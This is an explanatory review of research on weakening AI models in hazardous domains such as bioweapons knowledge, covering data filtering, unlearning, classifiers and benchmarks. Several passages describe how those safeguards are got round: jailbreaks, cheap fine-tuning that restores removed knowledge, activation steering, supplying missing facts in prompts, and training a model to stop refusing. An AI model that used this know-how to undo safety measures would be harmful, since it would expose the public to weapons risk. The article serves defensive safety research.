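# Deliberately weakening AI models in selected domains: feasibility, side effects and incentives

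## What does it mean to weaken an AI model in one domain?

Weakening an AI model in one domain means deliberately making it worse at a chosen subject or skill while keeping it good at everything else. The usual example is biology. A general-purpose model can explain cell division to a student, help a laboratory plan an experiment and summarise the research on a vaccine, but it may also be able to help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer might therefore want a model that knows biology but not how to make such a weapon.

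Some abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that much of what a vaccine manufacturer must know is also useful to a weapons maker. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort biological knowledge into three levels of hazard. They want a model to keep general biology, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell, but lose instructions for producing smallpox. Between these lies expert virology, including methods for reconstructing viruses. They propose removing this middle level, expecting the most hazardous knowledge to go with it, but it also includes research on viral vectors, which gene therapy uses.

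Several developers report that their tests no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from a meeting of more than 100 participants that May. Weakening a model in one domain raises three separate questions: whether a developer can do it at all, what else the model loses, and why a company would choose to make its own product worse. A method that reliably removes weapons knowledge may also remove knowledge of medical virology, and a company may see too little reason to pay for a method even if it has no side effects.

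### How a model acquires its abilities

A language model is a network of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous variety of text, from which it learns language and broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the resulting base model for use, for instance as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it in post-training, and anyone else who has the weights can use it too.

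A model's only task in pretraining is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Loss measures how badly it does this. The loss on a text is the average of −ln p over all its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one eighth would have a loss of 2.08. A high loss on virology papers suggests that the model has learned little virology.

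How the developer releases the model also matters. With closed weights, users can only send requests to the company's servers. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters and change them, and they can easily switch off any filter that sits outside the model. The developer cannot recall the copies. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so a dangerous ability in a closed model today may soon be available for download.

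### What should go and what should stay

The target domain is the subject or skill the developer wants the model to be bad at, in this case making biological weapons. An adjacent domain is one close to the target that the developer wants the model to stay good at, such as general biology. Retained abilities are everything the model should still do well, from biology to French grammar. Papers often call the data for the target the "forget set" and the data for the retained abilities the "retain set".

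Most experiments use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to produce models that are ignorant of medicine but competent in biology. They chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, and even fairly small models learn measurable amounts of medicine. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made the same choice in *DETER*. The substitution is sensible, but medicine is a broad subject with a vast literature, and success in removing it may not carry over to a narrow skill that draws on many fields.

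Knowledge also differs from ability. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Knowing facts about viruses is only part of being able to plan an experiment and work out why it failed. Rathi and Radford concede that their filter removes text related to medical knowledge, though ideally it would remove any text that improves medical capability. Some of that text may not look medical.

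### Refusing, hiding and lacking an ability

Suppose a casual user asks three models for the same help with a dangerous virus, and none gives a useful answer. The first has the ability to help, but post-training has taught it to decline. The second still has the ability in its weights, but a later intervention has disrupted its use, so ordinary questions produce only errors or nonsense. The third never learned the material.

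Models that refuse to use an ability, hide it or lack it respond differently to elicitation, which means any effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. A cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, may be enough to overcome a refusal. A hidden ability takes more work to recover, but it still exists. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared the internal activity of a model that had certain knowledge with that of a model trained to lose it, layer by layer, and used the differences to steer the weakened model back. Much of the supposedly lost knowledge returned, which suggests that the training had suppressed it rather than removed it. If a model lacks the ability, the attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

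*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, grades the possibilities in a similar way. In the weakest form, the model only stops producing the material under standard prompts. In a stronger form, the knowledge inside the network is weaker but partly recoverable. True forgetting requires the model to behave like one trained from scratch without the material, which the survey treats as an open challenge for large language models. Experimenters can test for it by training such a model and comparing the two.

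Even a model that has never seen the material can learn it later. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with enough data or computing power could partly restore the lost ability in any weakened model. Lacking an ability is therefore a matter of degree. Capability suppression means any drop in performance in the target domain, whether or not the ability is still inside the model. Capability removal means suppression that survives both prompting and modest further training. "Modest" has no agreed size, so a claim of removal means little unless it specifies the amount of training.

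How much the distinction matters depends on what an attacker can access. A company that keeps its weights closed can watch for suspicious requests and back up the model's refusals with other checks. Once the weights are public, anyone can fine-tune the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier attempts at tamper-resistant models.

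### Where a developer can act

A developer can intervene at four stages.

- Data: data filtering takes material about the target domain out of the training text before the model learns from it.
- Pretraining: gradient routing makes chosen data update only chosen parts of the network, so that the developer can later switch those parts off. Another method, which Glarou and Jaggi tested, interrupts ordinary training at intervals with steps that push the loss on target text up.
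- Post-training: refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. A developer can also withhold training on a skill, such as attacking software, and leave the model with whatever it picked up elsewhere.
- Deployment: a safety classifier, a separate program, flags requests or answers in a restricted domain so that the company can block them or send them to another model.

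Acting early brings the model closer to real ignorance but is harder to reverse or vary between users. Roland and colleagues note that a company relying on filtering alone would have to train a separate model for every combination of abilities it wanted to offer. A classifier leaves the ability intact, and the company can adjust the classifier at any time or let a vetted virologist past it.

### How researchers measure the weakness

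The easiest way to measure weakening is by the model's loss on text from the domain. Rathi and Radford measured loss on medical articles (the target domain), biology preprints (the adjacent domain), and papers from other sciences and philosophy (the rest). A successful intervention raises the medical loss and leaves the others unchanged. This measure works even on models too small to beat chance in an exam. But predicting text differs from using knowledge, and one of their filtering methods acts directly on the loss, which makes that method look more effective than it is. They therefore also gave their largest models exam questions and open-ended questions.

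The standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) by Li and colleagues. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because a public test containing real weapons instructions would help attackers, experts wrote questions about precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it and closely related topics. The biology questions follow the stages of a weapons project, from choosing an agent to building and testing it. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

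Li and colleagues think that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the test tracks more dangerous knowledge. The comparison did not measure practical laboratory skill, and a low score alone does not show whether an ability is missing or hidden.

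The test can also make a model with no relevant knowledge appear to have a good deal of it. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They built two stricter versions. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, without showing the options together.

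Researchers usually check retained abilities with MMLU, a benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It covers 57 subjects across the humanities and sciences, at levels from elementary to professional, and has about 14,000 four-option questions according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025). An average over so many subjects can hide damage to subjects close to the target. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning to Zephyr-7B, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its virology score fell steeply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology. They exclude virology and medical genetics from both groups because those subjects overlap with the WMDP questions.

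All of these scores measure the model as it stands. To find out whether an ability is gone or only hidden, experimenters test the model again after trying to elicit the ability. Roland and colleagues fine-tune each weakened model on about half a million tokens from the target domain and use its best result as the score. Glarou and Jaggi instead count how many tokens of medical text a weakened model must train on before it predicts such text as well as an ordinary model does.

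Their figures show why the second test is necessary. At about one billion parameters, a model that had been both filtered and unlearned did worse on medical questions than one that they had filtered and suppressed during pretraining, so unlearning looked more effective by that measure. Yet the unlearned model caught up after 0.15 million tokens, while the other needed 2.09 million. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also concludes from the wider literature that stronger suppression need not mean better removal. The larger token count is about fourteen times the smaller, but only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used in pretraining.

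Compute slowdown expresses weakness in terms of compute, the number of calculations spent on training. Rathi and Radford train a series of ordinary models with increasing amounts of compute and plot each model's loss in the target domain. They then read off the plot how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match the weakened model's loss. The slowdown is the weakened model's compute divided by that amount.

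If a developer trains a weakened model with 10²¹ calculations and its loss on virology text equals that of an ordinary model trained with 10¹⁹, the slowdown is 100, because the ordinary model needed a hundredth of the compute. In the retained domains, the slowdown should stay close to 1. Roland and colleagues use nearly the inverse of this measure, a compute ratio, which would be 0.01 for this model on virology. They compare weakened models with a single ordinary model at successive points in its training, whereas Rathi and Radford use a series of finished models.

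The largest slowdown that Rathi and Radford report is above 7,000, for medicine, in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. Slowdowns can be this large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows, roughly in proportion to C^(−α), where C is compute and α is a small number. The slowdown is then the ratio of the weakened model's loss to that of an ordinary model with equal compute, raised to the power 1/α. If α were 0.05, a loss only 26% higher would mean a slowdown of about 100.

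A slowdown of 100 compares the weakened model with an ordinary model that has had less training. An attacker who has the weights starts from a model that is already competent in language and general biology and only has to add the missing part, so restoring the ability need not take a hundred times the original training budget.

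## Does filtering the training data keep a model ignorant of a subject?

Data filtering is the most direct way to try to make an ability absent from a model rather than hidden, because it removes the material before training. On some tests, filtered models score no better than chance on the target domain, and their other scores hardly change. On other tests, half or more of the knowledge remains. A filtered model can also learn the subject later from suitable text, and in the cases that researchers have priced, the computing cost less than $100.

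### From raw text to a filtered model

A pretraining corpus holds hundreds of millions of documents, so a program has to label them. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist followed by a classifier. To build the blocklist, they used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. Documents containing at least two of these terms went on to the classifier, a small language model that they had trained on labelled examples to estimate the probability that a document is hazardous. Checking for listed terms takes little compute and cleared about 92% of the documents, so the slower classifier had to process only the remaining 8%.

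The developer then sets a threshold and removes every document whose estimated probability of being hazardous is above it. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, or about 1%. In the last stage of training, which uses more scientific text, this removed 4.96% of the documents, compared with 2.02% for a threshold of 0.5.

Removing documents leaves less text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues made up the difference by training the filtered models on a little of the remaining text twice. In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues started from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered sets had the same number of examples (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). A developer can also replace the removed documents with safe text from a related subject, such as ordinary biology.

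Finally, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the filtered text. Labelling added at most 0.83% to the computing that O'Brien and colleagues used for training. The training runs took a computing contract worth $476,000, for models far smaller than commercial ones, and changing the filter requires a new run. Filtering only the later part of the training text is a poor shortcut, since Rathi and Radford found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training.

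### How much harmless text a filter throws away

A filter's recall is the share of hazardous documents it catches, and its precision is the share of caught documents that are hazardous. Lowering the threshold for removing a document raises recall and usually lowers precision, so the developer misses less hazardous text but throws away more harmless text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a later paper on a rival method, cites a filter with only 44% precision at 98% recall, which led to the removal of over 8% of the training data. These numbers do appear in O'Brien and colleagues' paper, but they describe the keyword blocklist alone, not the classifier. The precision also comes from a special test set rather than from the training corpus. Taken at face value, the numbers give:

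harmless documents lost = (1 − precision) × share removed = 0.56 × 8.42% ≈ 4.7% of the corpus

The corpus had about 410 million documents, so the blocklist would have discarded about 19 million harmless ones.

The real loss was probably larger. Precision depends on how common hazardous text is, and about 36% of the test documents were hazardous, far more than on the web. Llama 3.3 70B labelled about 75,000 web documents that the blocklist had flagged, to provide training examples for the classifier. It marked only about 8,500 as hazardous, which gives a better estimate of the blocklist's precision, 11%. The classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, also confirmed about 11% of what the blocklist had flagged (0.94% of the corpus out of 8.42%). The two estimates are not independent, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels. If they are right, the blocklist discarded about 31 million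 harmless documents, or 7.5% of the corpus, to remove 4 million hazardous ones.

Much of that harmless text was probably biology and medicine, since the blocklist includes terms such as "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". Adding the classifier keeps most of this text but also lets through some hazardous documents that the blocklist alone would have caught.

Missed text also matters, since even at 98% recall, about 70,000 hazardous documents would have stayed in the corpus. When Rathi and Radford flipped a random share of their own classifier's labels, a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold partly makes up for a poor classifier because it removes nearly all of the target text. It also removes a lot of other text, but a large enough model can still learn the other subjects from what is left. However, the strictest filters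 worsened the models' predictions in every domain.

### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They compared one unfiltered model with four filtered ones. For the filtered models, they screened the data in each of two training stages with either the blocklist alone or the blocklist followed by the classifier. The hazard scores below come from the two stricter versions of the WMDP biology questions, on which guessing scores 25%. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

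| Filter in main stage (500 billion tokens) | Filter in final stage (50 billion tokens) | Hazard score, options shown together | Hazard score, answers judged separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
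| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones scored close to chance. When they saw the four options together, their lead over guessing was between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's. Some of that lead may come from ruling out implausible options rather than from knowing biology. Unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the low scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, and both gained only about two points on the hazard questions.

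Filtering barely changed the general scores. The largest loss on MMLU was 1.8 points, and replacing the removed text seems to have prevented even that. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model using only the blocklist to filter the main stage. In the final stage, they replaced the documents they removed with others that contained blocklist terms but had passed the classifier, probably mostly ordinary biology and medicine. That model scored 44.8% on MMLU, compared with 44.9% for the unfiltered model and 43.2% for the one filtered with only the blocklist in both stages. Filtering also removed fewer of its final-stage documents than it did for the blocklist-only model, so the replacement text may not fully explain the difference. Its higher general average comes mostly from a single reading test.

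Adding false information after filtering worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite hazardous papers with wrong technical content, then mixed them into the training data for the final stage. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the hazard scores. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

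Even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. It scored 43% on the stricter multiple-choice questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a small model from acquiring a modest amount of factual knowledge. It did not test whether filtering would stop a model from planning experiments.

Chen and colleagues filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data. With the filter, the model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they report as a 33% relative drop. On the same scale, O'Brien and colleagues' filters produced drops of 35% to 50% when the options were shown together and 84% to 100% when the answers were judged separately.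 Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant loss, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

The model was already scoring close to chance, so a drop of 2.9 points is weak evidence about how filtering would affect models with extensive weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge. Anthropic has since expressed doubts about filtering (see the next section).

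A classifier's test score is a poor guide to how ignorant the resulting model will be, so a developer has to train a model to find out. Chen and colleagues compared six classifiers. They had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on examples written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions on what counts as harmful, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they tried it as a second check after the small model. A model trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers think that real web pages may differ too much from the artificial test documents.

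### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude because one document can cover several subjects. A news story about a farm may mention salmonella in one sentence, and a medical article may contain pages of statistics. When Rathi and Radford applied a document classifier to a corpus of educational web pages, it labelled 18% of the pages as medical, but only half of the tokens in those pages were about medicine. Many of the pages that a document filter would keep also contained a few medical words. The researchers therefore built a filter that works on single tokens.

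The researchers labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They found 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of them strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of the features at all, so that it could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a classifier with 224 million parameters, which labelled the rest.

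They tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens:

- Loss masking leaves the medical words in the text, but training does not reward the model for predicting them. The model still reads them as context for the words that follow, and can pick up some of their meaning that way.
- Removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder and also skips the prediction. The model never sees the word, but it has to learn from sentences with holes in them.

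Rathi and Radford varied the share of filtered tokens from 3% to 50% in models with 521 million parameters. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently harmed performance on biology less than document filtering did.

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. For the largest model, removing tokens produced the compute slowdown of more than 7,000-fold mentioned earlier, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents.

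The 7,000-fold slowdown is less certain than the 30-fold one. Rathi and Radford increased training text in step with model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the size. Their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, therefore used about 1/900 of the compute of the largest. The 7,000-fold figure appears to rest on extending the trend for ordinary models well below that smallest model, while the 30-fold figure lies within the range they trained.

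Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with one-billion-parameter models, filtering 20% of the text with each method, and found a less clear advantage for token filtering. They measured loss on the correct answers to exam questions, which rises as the model assigns those answers lower probability. Token filtering raised the loss by 3.04 in medicine and 1.01 in biology, while document filtering raised it by 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering had the larger effect, but it was not much more selective in this test, since the increase in biology was about a third of the increase in medicine under both methods.

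Rathi and Radford's exam results agree with their loss measurements. Their largest filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. On the licensing questions and the medical part of MMLU, token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered model. Token filtering also lowered the biology score slightly, but scores outside biology and medicine did not fall.

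They also asked the models health questions that people often type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the main text, token filtering made answers four times less coherent and relevant and ten times less correct, but a figure caption gives factors of three and up to twenty. Document filtering had a weaker effect.

When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, a model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat. Neither answer indicated that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Filtering may therefore keep useful instructions from a would-be attacker, but it may also cause a model to give ordinary patients confident nonsense.

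### How quickly a filtered model can learn the subject

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The contrast was sharper with harmless data. Further training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' scores on the hazard questions, because those models had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

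In absolute terms, the protection is modest. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such attack takes about 10 hours on a single high-end chip, or $50, if the attacker already has the papers. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands. They expect good data to be the bottleneck, and note that creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000.

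How far this protects a model depends on whether the removed material is available elsewhere. Text filtered from a web corpus is already public. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents they removed, but someone else could run a similar filter over a public corpus and keep the documents it flags. Most of these would be harmless biology, and an attacker would need some expertise to sort them. Knowledge that was never on the web would be harder to obtain, but it would be absent from a web corpus even without filtering.

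Other experiments found much faster recovery. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical articles until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as long after token removal as after an unlearning method, three times as long after loss masking, and only one and a half times as long after document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's models with about one billion parameters, recovery took 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering. Both figures are less than a thousandth of the 305 million tokens in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

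Part of this difference probably comes from what the experiments measured. To match an ordinary model at predicting medical articles, a model may need to learn little more than their vocabulary and style, which it can pick up quickly, while answering exam questions requires particular facts. The subjects and model sizes also differed, so neither number shows how long it would take to teach a large model to help with a weapon.

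Maiwald and colleagues tested recovery in protein language models, a field closer to the actual danger. These models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation changes a protein. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. For the largest models, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for others. Most of the drop was in one family, the retroviruses.

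Further training on the removed sequences restored performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning only on permitted data, in this case laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, recovered 63% of the performance the filtered model had lost on viral mutations, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training still did better. Data from a neighbouring subject can evidently restore part of an ability, but unrelated text did not help the models of O'Brien and colleagues.

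The evidence on whether larger models are harder to restore is mixed. Maiwald and colleagues found that restoring larger models cost more money and took more data as a share of the original training data. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more.

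An attacker may be able to get around filtering without training the model, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could use facts in the prompt that they had not learned in training. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the team tried. They suggest that a company with closed weights could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

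### Whether an ignorant model can learn to refuse

Filtering might also interfere with other safeguards. Developers usually want a model to decline dangerous questions rather than make up answers, and one objection to filtering is that a model must understand a subject to recognise questions about it. Earlier work on toxic language supports this objection. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025, not the Li who worked on WMDP) found that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity and harder to train to respond to it properly.

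Rathi and Radford got the opposite result with medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds, repeating the experiment with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

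Rathi and Radford's explanation is that medical text is easier than toxic text for a model to recognize without having trained on it. To recognize medical text, the model only has to separate unfamiliar words from familiar ones. Toxic text mostly consists of words that also occur in harmless text, so the model has to judge how a writer is using them, and it needs examples to learn that. In support, Rathi and Radford found that a simple classifier applied to the internal activity of filtered models could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one applied to an unfiltered model.

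O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar line between knowledge and propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A filter can remove precise scientific facts because they come from a small part of the training data, but insulting somebody or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge. They tested this idea on another team's two 1.7-billion-parameter models, one of which was trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than the other, and it produced harmful answers more often when the prompt was filled with examples of them.

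Recognising that a subject is unfamiliar allows only blunt refusals. Rathi and Radford found that small token-filtered models were clearly worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that has never read any virology might learn to decline all questions about viruses, but it would have trouble declining a question about making a virus more contagious while attempting one about a vaccine. The good result also depends on removing single tokens rather than whole documents. O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues removed whole documents, which led to indiscriminate refusals in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

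## Does filtering still work for frontier models with search tools?

Most of the filtered models described so far had fewer than 7 billion parameters and had to answer from memory. Frontier models, the most capable ones of their time, are far larger and can also search the web, run programs and reason at length before they answer. A larger model might infer more of the missing material from the data that remains, and a model with a search tool can look it up. Anthropic considered filtering out material on chemical and biological weapons but decided not to rely on it, partly because models can search for what was removed.

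### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained the decision in a post on X. He began with the idea's appeal, which is that if a model knew little about a dangerous topic, nobody could extract that knowledge by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about chemical and biological weapons, the effect on the model's abilities in those fields was fairly small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research might have improved them, but that an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk was worth it.

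Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more research with tools and relied less on what they had learned. Anthropic had also tried to filter such data (apparently examples of models doing research), but this did not give the company enough assurance. It chose safety classifiers instead, which it can update when somebody finds a new jailbreak. Wei did not rule out filtering for other purposes, such as keeping a model ignorant of research on how to control AI systems, or for subjects with hardly any legitimate use.

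This account and the experiment by Chen and colleagues may describe similar results, though they seem to clash. Chen and colleagues, who were Anthropic researchers, presented filtering as a success, but somebody deciding whether a model is safe to release could fairly call their drop of 2.9 percentage points a small effect. Wei gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had also run larger experiments.

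### Kyle O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, was glad that Wei had shared Anthropic's thinking but wanted more evidence before drawing conclusions. Wei had not said how much ordinary biology the models lost for a given reduction in dangerous ability, or whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages. Wei also had not said whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects, as O'Brien's team had, or whether the tests were textbook questions or multi-step tasks written by experts. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or had extrapolated from simpler ones.

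A test would make filtering look more damaging than it has to be if it used a crude blocklist without replacement text, and safer than it is if it left out search tools. O'Brien agreed that simple filtering would have trouble making precise cuts, but thought researchers still knew too little to say how precise a good filter could be.

O'Brien considered the case for filtering much stronger for open-weight models. A company that keeps its weights closed can debate whether filtering weakens a model's scientific ability too much, because it can rely on refusal training and classifiers instead. Users can remove both safeguards once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as promising for open-weight models, though it warns of high costs, labelling errors and damage to the quality of the training data.

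For closed models, O'Brien suggested training one base model on filtered data and splitting it into two versions late in training. The general version would go through ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. Its coverage of biology might extend to about the first year of a doctorate. The specialist version would continue pretraining on the removed text, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

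This proposal addresses Wei's worry about science better than the one about tools. Registered specialists would get the missing knowledge back, so the developer could filter more broadly. But students, doctors and small laboratories might never register. The general version could still search the literature, and someone with a first-year doctoral student's grasp of biology can follow many research papers.

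### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

In the online discussion of Wei's post, one participant claimed that Anthropic had already filtered weapons-related text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. According to this participant, Anthropic was trying to keep the model below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards and did not clearly succeed.

A model crosses the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic requires a set of protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3 for models above the threshold.

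Anthropic's documents from that month confirm the outcome but not the filtering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model mentions only general data cleaning and filtering, including the removal of duplicates and "classification", which could mean filtering out weapons text but could equally mean checking quality. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) and *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), both from Anthropic, describe classifiers, monitoring, exemptions for vetted users and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, but neither lists the filtering of training data among the safeguards. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic did not filter, because both documents cover protections around a finished model, whereas filtering would make the model itself less capable.

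Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold for stronger protections, regardless of what the company had removed. It announced that it had not determined whether the model needed these protections and was applying them as a precaution.

One of the main reasons was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% on average. Those who could also use Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every participant's plan contained critical errors. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk, but it judged the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

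On 33 questions about biological weapons, by contrast, Opus 4 outperformed human experts on 17, while two earlier Claude models each did so on 18. Opus 4's clearest gains were in using tools and completing multi-step tasks. A company that filtered out weapons facts while improving everything else might see this pattern, but a one-question difference is weak evidence. Anthropic also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

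Anthropic generally gave its models search and research tools when it tested their knowledge. To bring a model below the threshold, filtering would therefore have to reduce what the model can do even when it can look things up. The experiments with small models did not have to meet this standard.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI has been more open about filtering. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI screened the pretraining data for harmful text, especially hazardous biology, using a filter built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

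To measure the effect of the cut, the researchers compared the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests. OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so the researchers expected it to do better at biology. They trained both models to stop refusing and tested them again. The biology scores of gpt-oss were about what its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains. More encouragingly, they thought an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

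This is the most direct published evidence on a model of commercial size, and it is discouraging. But it tests a weak form of filtering, since halving the text on a subject still leaves a model a lot to learn from, and the two models may have differed in other ways. The comparison also gives little information about the filter for hazardous documents, because o4-mini differed in that its biology data had not been cut.

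The researchers then estimated what an attacker could do with the released weights. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests, use a web browser and solve biology problems.

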